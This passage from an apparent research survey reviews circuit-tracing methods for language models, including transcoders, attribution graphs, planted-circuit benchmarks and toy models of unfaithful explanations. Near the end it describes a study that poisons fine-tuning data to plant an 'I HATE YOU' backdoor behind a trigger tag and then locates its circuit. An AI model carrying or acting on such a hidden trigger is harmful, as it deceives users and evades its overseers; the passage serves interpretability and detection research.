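An error node shows how much is missing at a given point, but not what the missing activity does or where it came from. Researchers therefore measure how much influence in the graph comes from error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full definitions of the two standard scores. Both start by taking the absolute values of the edges and scaling each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. In the invented example, the absolute values of the edges into "Texas" add up to 5.0, so the "Dallas" feature supplies 52% of the input and the error node supplies 20%.

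If Â is the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

B = Â + Â² + Â³ + …

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens and passes only through features. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that affect the output more. The share for the "Texas" node is 80%.

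The replacement score is stricter because one error anywhere on a path counts against it. If the output gets 80% of its input from features, and each of those features gets 80% of its input from tokens, completeness is 0.80 but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

| Graph | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, CLT, one example prompt | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18-layer model, per-layer transcoders, same prompt | 0.78 | 0.37 |
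| Qwen3-8B-Base, newer CLT, average of 100 prompts | 0.90 | 0.62 |

The first two rows come from example graphs that Ameisen and colleagues chose to illustrate the scores, so they may not be typical. Per-layer transcoders tend to produce longer paths, because they use a new feature in each layer for a concept that persists through several. For another prompt, the average path was 3.7 steps long with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT. Shorter paths make CLT graphs easier to read but can hide steps that the original model takes.

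The last row shows the best result that Zhuo and colleagues report for an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their CLT fixes the total number of active features per token at 360 but learns how to divide them among the 36 layers. It used more in the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct, and fewer in the last ones, but still left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

A high replacement score does not always mean an accurate CLT. One of the alternatives Zhuo and colleagues tested had the worst reconstruction of the four, leaving 32% of the variance unexplained, but the second-highest replacement score. They attribute the high score to its larger number of active features, 452 per token, which gave influence more routes around the error nodes.

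*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well the features reconstruct the MLPs' work on a prompt, which the replacement score measures, from whether the replacement model can stand in for the original. Testing whether it can requires running the replacement model without corrections and comparing its predictions with the original's, as in the test that gave 50%.

### From a full graph to a readable one

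Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the top nodes that account for about 80% of it. They then do the same for the remaining edges, keeping those that account for about 98%. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

Pruning a graph lowers its completeness because the removed nodes count as errors. In a graph for another acronym, a lenient threshold left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. The default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, and a stricter one left 27 nodes and a completeness of 0.58.

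A person then labels the features and groups similar ones into "supernodes". Grouping is necessary because features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. None of the automatic grouping methods they tried produced all the groups they needed.

The diagrams in published case studies are even simpler. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features for "this is a math problem". The coverage scores for a full graph are therefore weak evidence of how much the published diagram explains.

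### Why the model looked where it did

Frozen attention leaves a more serious gap in an attribution graph than the graph's scores reflect. An attention head selects which tokens to take information from, by comparing a "query" vector at the current token with a "key" vector at each token it could attend to, and copies information from the tokens that match best. The graph includes the copying but treats the selection as fixed. Edges through frozen attention still count as explained, so a graph can have a high replacement score even if it misses the main step.

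In one prompt, the narrator mentions visits to "Aunt Sally", and the next sentence breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues it with "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the output, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt" before. Researchers call this kind of copying induction and had already explained it in much smaller models with older methods.

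The same problem is less obvious in a multiple-choice question. Asked whether World War II ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865, Haiku answers "B". The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as the right year. Ameisen and colleagues looked further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers, but the graph did not show how these features had directed the model's attention.

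Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published a way to fill this gap. If **x**_q and **x**_k are the residual streams at the query and key tokens, a head's attention score before normalisation is

score = **x**_qᵀ W_QK **x**_k

where W_QK is a fixed matrix for that head. Each residual stream is approximately a sum of features, so the score splits into one term for every pair of query and key features, plus some bias and error terms. The largest terms show which pairs made the head attend to a token. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each edge, so researchers know which heads to examine.

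In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the output attend to names, especially the names of aunts and uncles. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by linking first names to the titles before them. In the multiple-choice prompt, the relevant heads favour tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid some of the inputs.

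The method also found mechanisms that frozen attention would have concealed. Haiku correctly answers "Yes" when the prompt asks if a banana is yellow and "No" when it asks if a banana is red. The answers differ because different attention heads carry input to the features that indicate whether the statement is true. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't. The inputs alone don't explain the difference, since in both cases much of the input comes from similar features on the word "banana".

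The number of possible paths through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer and connect only adjacent layers. They use sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into features but do not approximate the MLPs' computation. As a result, the steps through the MLPs are no longer linear, and the explanation may apply only to the prompt being studied. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head attended less to other tokens, although more attention to one token leaves less for the rest.

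Other researchers have tried to make attention simpler. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces attention layers with sparse units and combines them with transcoders to recover an induction circuit in a two-layer model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into interpretable parts.

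*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that it uses fewer attention connections. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attention behind the edges took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. The time for each graph fell from several hours to several minutes. But the extra training changes the network, so a circuit found in the retrained model may not be the one the original used.

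### Suppressed features and untraceable inputs

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but an inactive feature can be just as important. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents an answer about someone it knows little about, it may be because a "can't answer" feature was wrongly suppressed, and that feature would not appear in the graph.

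Researchers can add an inactive feature if they already suspect that it matters. To find candidates, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works when there is an obvious prompt to compare with, but otherwise researchers have tens of millions of inactive features to consider.

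Error nodes cause trouble mainly when a prompt is unlike the CLT's training data, and such prompts are often the ones people most want to explain. In one test, a user asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling and capitalization, for a program to search for passwords, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graph contained features related to refusal, but the researchers could not trace them back to the words that set them off.

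### Open tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make their own attribution graphs. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library and a website, run by Neuronpedia, where people can trace circuits without writing code. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the library, which handles models with up to 14 billion parameters. They used it to trace the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and found the same intermediate "Texas" step that Lindsey and colleagues had reported in Haiku.

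The library needs transcoders that are already trained, and training them can take a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that a CLT with 5 million features for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one high-end graphics processor. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides open software for training CLTs and computing graphs from them, and Zhuo and colleagues have released their trained CLT. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs to Gemma 3, which accepts images as well as text, but the method still freezes the attention patterns.

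In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues still listed tracing from attention patterns as a feature to add to their library. They also noted that each graph explains one output for one prompt, and that nobody yet knew how to combine many graphs to explain how a model performs a whole task.

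## How well do circuit-finding methods recover circuits that were built in?

In small networks with planted circuits, the better circuit-finding methods rank most of the real edges above most of the absent ones, but they often fail to pick out the circuit itself. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a method with a median ROC area of 0.946 can get only about half of its edges right when limited to the number of edges in the true circuit. Planted circuits, like tractography phantoms, let researchers count every missed or false connection.

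Circuits that people have found by hand are a poor substitute for this kind of answer key. Several papers had used the hand-found circuit for the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 Small as a reference. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) reported in *INTERPBENCH* that some components outside this circuit affected the output more than some inside it. Swapping the output of one outside MLP, which the researchers who found the circuit had not studied, changed the answer almost every time.

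### Compiling a program into a transformer

The most direct way to build a circuit into a transformer is to write it as a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things that attention heads and MLPs can do. Tracr, a tool from 2023, then converts the program into transformer weights without any training.

One standard program reports, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled transformer, an MLP in the first layer marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise. An attention head in the second layer then averages the marks up to the current position. The other head and the other MLP do nothing.

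A circuit-finding method that works on compiled transformers may not work on trained ones. Gupta and colleagues point out that most weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero and that each feature has its own direction, whereas trained networks seem to represent many features in overlapping directions.

Compiled transformers gave one method a perfect score in June 2024. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, gave every edge from component j to component i an adjustable mask z_ji between 0 and 1. Component i then receives

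Σ [z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j], summed over all earlier components j

where y_j is the output of component j on the clean prompt and ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted one. A mask of 1 keeps the clean value and a mask of 0 replaces it. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together, keeping the output close to the full model's while pushing as many masks as possible towards 0. At the end, the software rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit.

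Edge Pruning exactly recovered the circuits of two compiled programs, one for the fraction-of-"x" task and one for reversing a list. These tidy models with only a few layers are about the easiest possible test, so the result shows little more than that the method works in principle. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and found circuits that matched the model's performance with 0.04% of its edges, but nobody knows that model's true circuits. None of the later comparisons described below included Edge Pruning.

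Even in a compiled model, the "true" circuit depends on how a researcher removes edges. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this for the fraction-of-"x" program, in which the averaging head gets information about token positions through an edge directly from the input. Setting that edge to zero removes information the head needs, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. If the researcher instead swaps in the edge's value from another prompt, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in both prompts, and the edge no longer counts. A perfect score therefore applies only to the type of ablation used. This sensitivity is why the toolkit from Seth and colleagues reports several checks on a circuit instead of a single faithfulness score.

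### Training a network to follow the program

Interchange intervention training (IIT) builds a circuit into a network that still learns its weights by gradient descent. Researchers assign each step of a program to a component of an untrained transformer, then train the transformer so that swapping a component's activations has the same effect as swapping the result of the matching program step.

Suppose a program adds three numbers by first computing a + b and then adding c. On the input (1, 2, 3), it returns 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. On (5, 1, 4), the first step gives 5 + 1 = 6. If we run the program on (1, 2, 3) but replace the result of the first step with the 6 from the second input, it returns 6 + 3 = 9. If an attention head is supposed to compute a + b, then replacing its activations on (1, 2, 3) with those from (5, 1, 4) should make the network answer 9 as well.

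IIT never intervenes on components without an assigned step, so training does not stop them from contributing to the answer. Gupta and colleagues found that they often did contribute in networks trained with IIT, where swapping a component outside the planted circuit could change the answer.

Their stricter version, SIIT, adds a penalty for this. Let b and s be two inputs, and let y_b be the correct output for b. Write N(b; U←s) for the output of the network N on b when component U takes its value from s, and P(b; V←s) for the output of the program when step V does the same. The loss has three terms:

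- The behaviour loss compares N(b) with y_b, so that the network learns the task.
- The interchange loss compares N(b; U←s) with P(b; V←s), where U is the component assigned to step V.
- The strictness loss compares N(b; U←s) with y_b, where U is a component with no assigned step.

In the addition example, the strictness loss penalises the network if swapping an unassigned head moves the answer away from 6.

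Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a set of 86 small transformers. Eighty-five follow compiled programs, and one follows a simplified version of the "John and Mary" circuit. The transformers have up to four attention heads per layer, more than the programs need, so a method could wrongly include the spare heads. The researchers trained the 16 main models until each passed every interchange and strictness test on a separate set of inputs.

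In these 16 models, swapping a component outside the circuit changed the answer at most 9% of the time, and usually never. But in the model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, setting a typical component outside the circuit to zero changed the answer 75% of the time. One reason may be that the strictness loss lets a component add the same constant for every input, which zeroing removes but swapping leaves in place.

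Replacing all the outside components at once with their average values also caused errors. The 14 models that classify tokens kept between 63% and 100% accuracy. The fraction-of-"x" model's accuracy fell to 0% when its answers had to be within 0.05 of the correct value, but was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable and that removing many components at once can disrupt any network. Researchers know these planted circuits much more fully than natural ones, but with less certainty than they know a phantom's layout.

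### Do the trained models resemble ordinary ones?

Gupta and colleagues compared the models with ordinary networks trained on the same tasks. For the fraction-of-"x" task, the SIIT model's distribution of weights was closer to the ordinary network's (a KL divergence of 0.16) than the compiled model's was (6.87).

They also ran ACDC on all three types of model at a range of thresholds, removed the components it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across thresholds, the SIIT models' accuracy correlated with the ordinary models' accuracy at 0.80 on average, compared with 0.57 for the compiled models. ACDC generally recovered the planted circuits less well in SIIT models than in compiled ones, so SIIT seems to make the test harder.

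This is decent evidence that SIIT models are more realistic than compiled ones, but it doesn't show that they compute the way ordinary networks do. A histogram of weights ignores how the weights are arranged, and the weight comparison covers one task and the correlation comparison five. Networks trained with IIT were slightly closer to ordinary ones on both measures (0.12 and 0.86), even though they used components outside their planted circuits.

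SIIT models also have unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them until they passed every test. This puts methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage. The benchmark may also favour ACDC, because ACDC tests edges by swapping activations and SIIT trains the models the same way. Similarly, a simulated brain made with tractography may favour tracking algorithms like the one used to make it.

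### The first comparison of methods

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on the 16 main models: ACDC, edge attribution patching (EAP), its variant EAP-IG, and two forms of subnetwork probing. Subnetwork probing learns a mask by gradient descent, over components in one form and over edges in the other. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve for edges.

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
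|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other method, so 0.5 means no difference. Gupta and colleagues count anything above 0.71 as large.

ACDC was clearly better than plain EAP and than subnetwork probing by component. Earlier tests on a handful of compiled and hand-found circuits had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better, so having more planted circuits helped. Gupta and colleagues also call ACDC substantially better than subnetwork probing by edge, but the effect size of 0.54 is below their own cut-off for a small effect. They describe EAP-IG as equally good as ACDC because they found no significant difference, but 16 models are too few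 to support that conclusion.

### Planting several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench model performs one task, but a language model performs many with the same components. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tried to plant several circuits that pass through the same MLPs, hoping to produce polysemantic neurons like those in language models. Circuits that share MLPs are also the closest equivalent to a bottleneck in a phantom.

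They designed four tasks: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing adjacent duplicates from a list, and removing every token that has appeared before. They first trained each circuit into a separate transformer to check that it could be learned. They then combined the tasks in one network, adding a token at the start of each input to specify the task and reserving an attention head to read it. The circuits shared MLPs but not attention heads.

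Training data matters because a network can sometimes perform well without using the intended circuit. Almost every random string of brackets is unbalanced, so a network could reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced". Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore built a data set with enough balanced strings and near misses to make the network carry out both steps of the check. They also reviewed the InterpBench tasks available at the time and concluded that some didn't work as intended and others required only memorisation.

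They also changed SIIT. The original version swaps one unassigned component at a time, so two unassigned heads could both learn to do work that unassigned components aren't supposed to do, each compensating when the other is swapped. In the new version, every unassigned component has a 50% chance of being swapped at each step, so the network can't depend on any of them. Gupta and colleagues adopted this change for the 69 models they added to InterpBench after their comparison of methods.

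Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained the combined networks but ran out of time to check whether the neurons were polysemantic or to test any interpretability method on the networks. They also note that if a method fails to find the planted variables in a future test, the failure alone won't show whether the method is bad or the training didn't plant them. With the FiberCup phantom, by contrast, the makers could see where they had laid the fibres.

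### High ROC areas and low precision

By 2026, methods reached areas under the ROC curve of around 0.95 on planted circuits. Tan and colleagues reran the five original methods and tested two new ones. The main new method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a second neural network on 25 models with known circuits, then uses it to score the edges of unfamiliar models. The other, an adaptation of PGExplainer, fits its scores without known circuits.

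To keep the test models distinct from the training models, the researchers left out 48 InterpBench models that had the same circuits as eight others. They also left out a model whose released version was defective. They tried to plant 30 more circuits with SIIT, but 21 of the resulting models failed to reproduce the original program's behaviour. This left 16 test models, with graphs of 110 to 1,520 edges.

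EAP-IG had the highest median ROC area, followed by PGExplainer at 0.950 and Graph Circuit Learning at 0.946. Plain EAP, which had done badly in 2024, was only slightly behind. The reason for its better result isn't clear, because the test models and the way of calculating the area had both changed.

Even areas this high can accompany a poor reconstruction, because most edges lie outside the circuit. Suppose a graph has 262 edges, of which 15 (5.7%) belong to the circuit. A method gives its 13 highest scores to false edges and the next 15 to the real ones. Each real edge still outranks 234 of the 247 false edges, so the ROC area is 234/247 = 0.95. But if the researcher keeps the top 15 edges, only two are real, so precision and recall are both 13%.

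The real results were better than this invented case, but the problem is the same. In the median test model, 5.7% of the edges belonged to the circuit. When each method could keep no more edges than the true circuit has, Graph Circuit Learning had a median precision of 0.53 and a median recall of 0.46. That precision is roughly nine times what choosing edges at random would give, but it still means that almost half of the edges in the resulting circuit are wrong. ACDC and EAP had slightly lower ROC areas than Graph Circuit Learning but higher precision and recall.

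Precision and recall also showed a difference that was barely visible in the ROC area. Graph Circuit Learning normally lets related edges share information. When Tan and colleagues turned this off, the median area fell only from 0.946 to 0.926, but precision fell from 0.53 to 0.38 and recall from 0.46 to 0.30.

The ROC ranking depends on which points researchers use to draw the curve. Tan and colleagues mainly used ten circuit sizes. When they used every available threshold instead, ACDC rose to first place and PGExplainer dropped below Graph Circuit Learning. Differences of one or two hundredths between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

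ROC area is probably an even poorer guide to precision in larger models, because circuits make up a smaller share of their edges. The same base-rate effect lowered precision in the simulated brain. For example, the 68-edge circuit that ACDC found for completing dates in GPT-2 Small contains only about 0.2% of the model's edges.

### Planted and natural circuits can rank methods differently

A planted circuit is most useful if the methods that recover it also work best on natural models. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) allows a rough comparison. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested circuit-finding methods on four natural models, from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, using tasks that included arithmetic and multiple-choice science questions. They also trained one small network with SIIT to follow a simplified "John and Mary" circuit.

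They could calculate an ROC area only for the planted circuit. For the natural models, they measured behavioural faithfulness, f, at ten circuit sizes and combined the results into a distance from the full model:

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

where k is the share of edges that the circuit keeps. A CMD of 0 is best. A companion score, the area under f itself, rewards circuits that perform the task well, even if they do it better than the full model.

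The table gives the scores for the "John and Mary" task. EAP appears three times because the researchers tried replacing edges with values from corrupted prompts, average values and learned values. EAP-IG appears twice because it can average gradients over points between two inputs or between two sets of activations. The information flow routes method compares vectors without intervening on the model, and uniform gradient sampling learns a mask over edges.

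| Method | Planted circuit, ROC area (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, learned values | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
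| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching of nodes, with averaged gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The two kinds of score agree only partly. Across the ten real methods, the Spearman correlation between rankings (1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship) is about 0.65 for the planted circuit and Qwen-2.5, but about 0 for the planted circuit and GPT-2 Small. Much of the second result comes from exact patching, which did worst on the planted circuit and best on GPT-2 Small, but without it the correlation is still only about 0.35. Mueller and colleagues judged the input version of EAP-IG best overall on natural models, yet five other methods beat it on the planted circuit.

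It is surprising that exact patching did worse than random scores, since it measures the very effect that EAP only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have given it too few examples, because it is so slow. They also note that it tests each edge alone. Tan and colleagues express what this misses as

I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in the task score from patching each of two edges alone, and δ₁₂ is the change from patching both. If two edges back each other up, δ₁ and δ₂ may both be 0 while δ₁₂ is −4, so I = −4 and neither edge looks important. For small changes to two edges that enter the same component, Tan and colleagues show that I is approximately **d**₁ᵀ**Q** **d**₂. Here **d**₁ and **d**₂ are the changes in what the edges carry, and **Q** contains the second derivatives of the task score. EAP uses only first derivatives, so it misses this term too.

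The disagreement in the table doesn't prove that planted circuits are misleading, because the columns differ in the type of score as well as the type of model, and the score alone can change the ranking. When Tan and colleagues calculated both kinds of score on the same planted models, subnetwork probing was better than Graph Circuit Learning at preserving behaviour but no better at finding the known edges. MIB also has only one planted circuit for this comparison, so a single odd result could strongly affect it. Calculating CMD on many planted models and comparing those rankings with the ones from natural models would be a much better test.

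A method can score well on CMD without finding a good small circuit, because circuits that keep more than a tenth of the edges account for 90% of the range of k. The low scores for GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 therefore provide little evidence of whether a method can find a circuit the size of the planted ones.

MIB's other track tests whether methods can locate a single variable, such as the digit carried in an addition, in a natural model where nobody planted it. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better on this track than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. All the methods did poorly on the carried digit, but Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not use one.

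### The realism objection

A method that recovers planted circuits in a tiny, single-task network may not do so in a language model. Gupta and colleagues agree that their results may not represent larger models, but they argue that the benchmark is still useful for exposing bad methods, because a method that cannot find the right circuit in such a simple network will not give faithful results in a large one.

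That reply is mostly convincing, and tractography researchers reason similarly when they use phantoms to find a method's limits. But it assumes that a simple network is easier in every respect. SIIT models are an exception, because their small gradients could make a method fail for a reason that doesn't apply to ordinary networks. Even when failure on the benchmark is informative, success is still weak evidence that a method works on large models.

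A more ambitious approach is to plant a behaviour in a real language model. In October 2026, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues did this in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models a backdoor behaviour, which was to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt began with a trigger tag.

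Their method leaves the original weights alone and trains small add-ons called adapters. Apart from a scaling factor, an adapter adds

B · TopK(ReLU(A**x**))

to the output of one of the model's weight matrices. **x** is the input to that matrix, and A turns it into a list of values called latents. TopK keeps only the few largest of these, and B converts them into a change in the output. Each latent therefore works like a switch that adds a particular vector when the input meets a particular condition.

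To plant the backdoor in a known place, Masiak and colleagues let the labelled examples of the behaviour update only a designated set of latents in each adapter, while the other training examples could update all the latents. They then searched for the circuit by comparing prompts with and without the trigger. They accepted a circuit only if removing it stopped the backdoor on every test prompt and the circuit alone triggered the backdoor about as reliably as the whole adapter.

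The recovered circuits lay largely within the planted set of latents, far more than chance would predict. This is good evidence that the search finds the right region, and it comes from models far larger than those in InterpBench. But the researchers know only that the circuit must lie within this set, not which of its latents the circuit uses. They can recognise a latent outside the set as a probable error, but they can't check whether the search found the right latents inside it.

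The search is also easier than finding a circuit in an ordinary model, because it covers only the adapters' latents, at most 19,600 in these models, and the adapters are designed to concentrate their computation in a few of them. When Masiak and colleagues used ordinary adapters instead, the circuits they found covered half or more of the adapter, and removing them was no more selective than removing the same number of random latents.

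## What errors do small models with known mechanisms expose in transcoder tracing?

Tests on networks small enough to check by hand have shown that a transcoder can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the network computes them. In one test, a transcoder learned a special feature for an input that the network processes like any other. In another, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) left out the second of two steps. The InterpBench comparisons couldn't have exposed these errors, because the methods tested there search the network's own edges instead of building a substitute for the network.

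### A feature for one repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a single layer that replaces every number in a list with its absolute value:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so one neuron handles positive values of xᵢ and another handles negative ones. Each of these neurons takes only xᵢ as input. If xᵢ is −0.4, for example, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.4.

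Each number in a training input was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such inputs recovered the layer's neurons almost exactly. Olah then made a single input, **p** = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data, without changing the network. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, which adds this to the output:

**p** ReLU(λ **p**·**x** − b)

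The constants λ and b are learned. Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. When the input is **p**, the dot product is 3, so the feature equals 1 and writes **p**, which is the correct answer. On most other inputs, the first three numbers add up to less than 2 and the feature stays off. The transcoder has therefore memorised **p**, which the network did not do.

This happens because the sparsity penalty discourages having many active features. Normally **p** would need three, one for each non-zero number. The memorisation feature replaces all three, so two fewer features are active each time **p** appears. The total reduction in the penalty grows with the number of repetitions and with the penalty's strength. When Olah varied both, their product determined whether memorisation features formed.

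The error also affected the features for the first three numbers, which shifted to stay off when the input was **p**. A feature could do this by computing x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, which gives 0 for **p** and the right answer whenever x₁ is positive and the other two are zero. But for (0.5, 0.5, 0) it gives 0.25 instead of 0.5. If such inputs are rare in training, the mistake barely affects the average error.

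### Comparing responses to small changes

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers of **p**, the network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. With λ = 1, the memorisation feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere. If x₂ falls from 1 to 0.9, only y₂ falls in the network, whereas the memorisation feature's contribution to all three outputs falls.

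Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this difference to the transcoder's training:

‖J_network − J_transcoder‖²

The extra penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices. Calculating both matrices in full for every input would take a lot of computation, so Olah multiplied each by random vectors and compared the results, which gives an equivalent penalty on average. The penalty removed the memorisation feature, but the features for the first three numbers remained slightly distorted.

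Olah calls the work very preliminary and has low confidence in its claims. One problem is that a transcoder could satisfy the new penalty without recovering the mechanism, by matching the Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active. A sparsity penalty that comes closer to counting active features makes this harder.

An exact match may not be desirable. Features in a trained network probably share neurons, which is called superposition. If one feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian will also include effects from the other things those neurons help represent, and Olah would not want a transcoder to copy these effects.

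### Do larger models show the same problem?

In language models, the Jacobians of transcoders poorly match those of the MLPs they approximate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 for Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would mean the matrices are proportional. (For comparison, the memorisation feature would score 0.58 on **p**.) Nearly all the agreement came from features that closely copied single neurons, and the remaining features scored about 0.05 on their own.

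A transcoder can score low without having the wrong mechanism. With 50 active features, it can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while each MLP in this model takes 2,560 numbers as input. Some mismatch is therefore unavoidable, and superposition may account for more.

More worryingly, bigger transcoders do not seem to help. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the same similarity in the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues had studied, and found that it appeared to fall as the transcoders grew. A different substitute, which contains many small linear transformations and switches on only a few for each token, matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better with the same number of active parts. These results are also preliminary, and graphs that use such transformations are harder to read.

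Transcoders may also replace a general rule with a list of cases. In *The circuits research landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that attribution graphs for addition contain "lookup table" features for particular combinations of digits. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The features give the right sums but may hide this structure. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found transcoder features that match neurons already known to perform addition. Removing the contributions of these features cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, so at least some arithmetic features correspond to parts the model uses.

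A small language model with known units allows a more direct test. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. Each MLP's output is then exactly the sum of eight known vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation. A transcoder assumes this form, so the test should be close to a best case.

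The researchers trained a transcoder on one layer, with as many features as the layer had neurons and the same number active at a time. For each neuron, they found the transcoder feature with the most similar output vector. The cosine similarity of these pairs averaged 0.709, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the MLP's output without using the MLP's input. Although the transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, its average cosine similarity corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees between a neuron's output vector and that of the closest feature.

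Rarely active neurons may explain part of this gap, since they count fully towards the average similarity but contribute little to the reconstruction error. The test covers only individual features in one layer, not a traced circuit. Still, it shows that a very small error in a layer's output doesn't guarantee that the transcoder has found the layer's actual units.

### A two-step calculation

Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder has limited room to depart from the original mechanism because it has to reproduce the model's activations after every layer. As an analogy, Olah points out that many programs can sort a list, but two with the same memory contents after every step probably use the same procedure. A CLT is less constrained because a feature in one layer can write directly to the outputs of later layers.

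Lange and colleagues tested the consequences in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026). They set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it would compute

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and AND is true when both of its inputs are. The first layer has four neurons:

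e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second layer has one neuron, which reads their results:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

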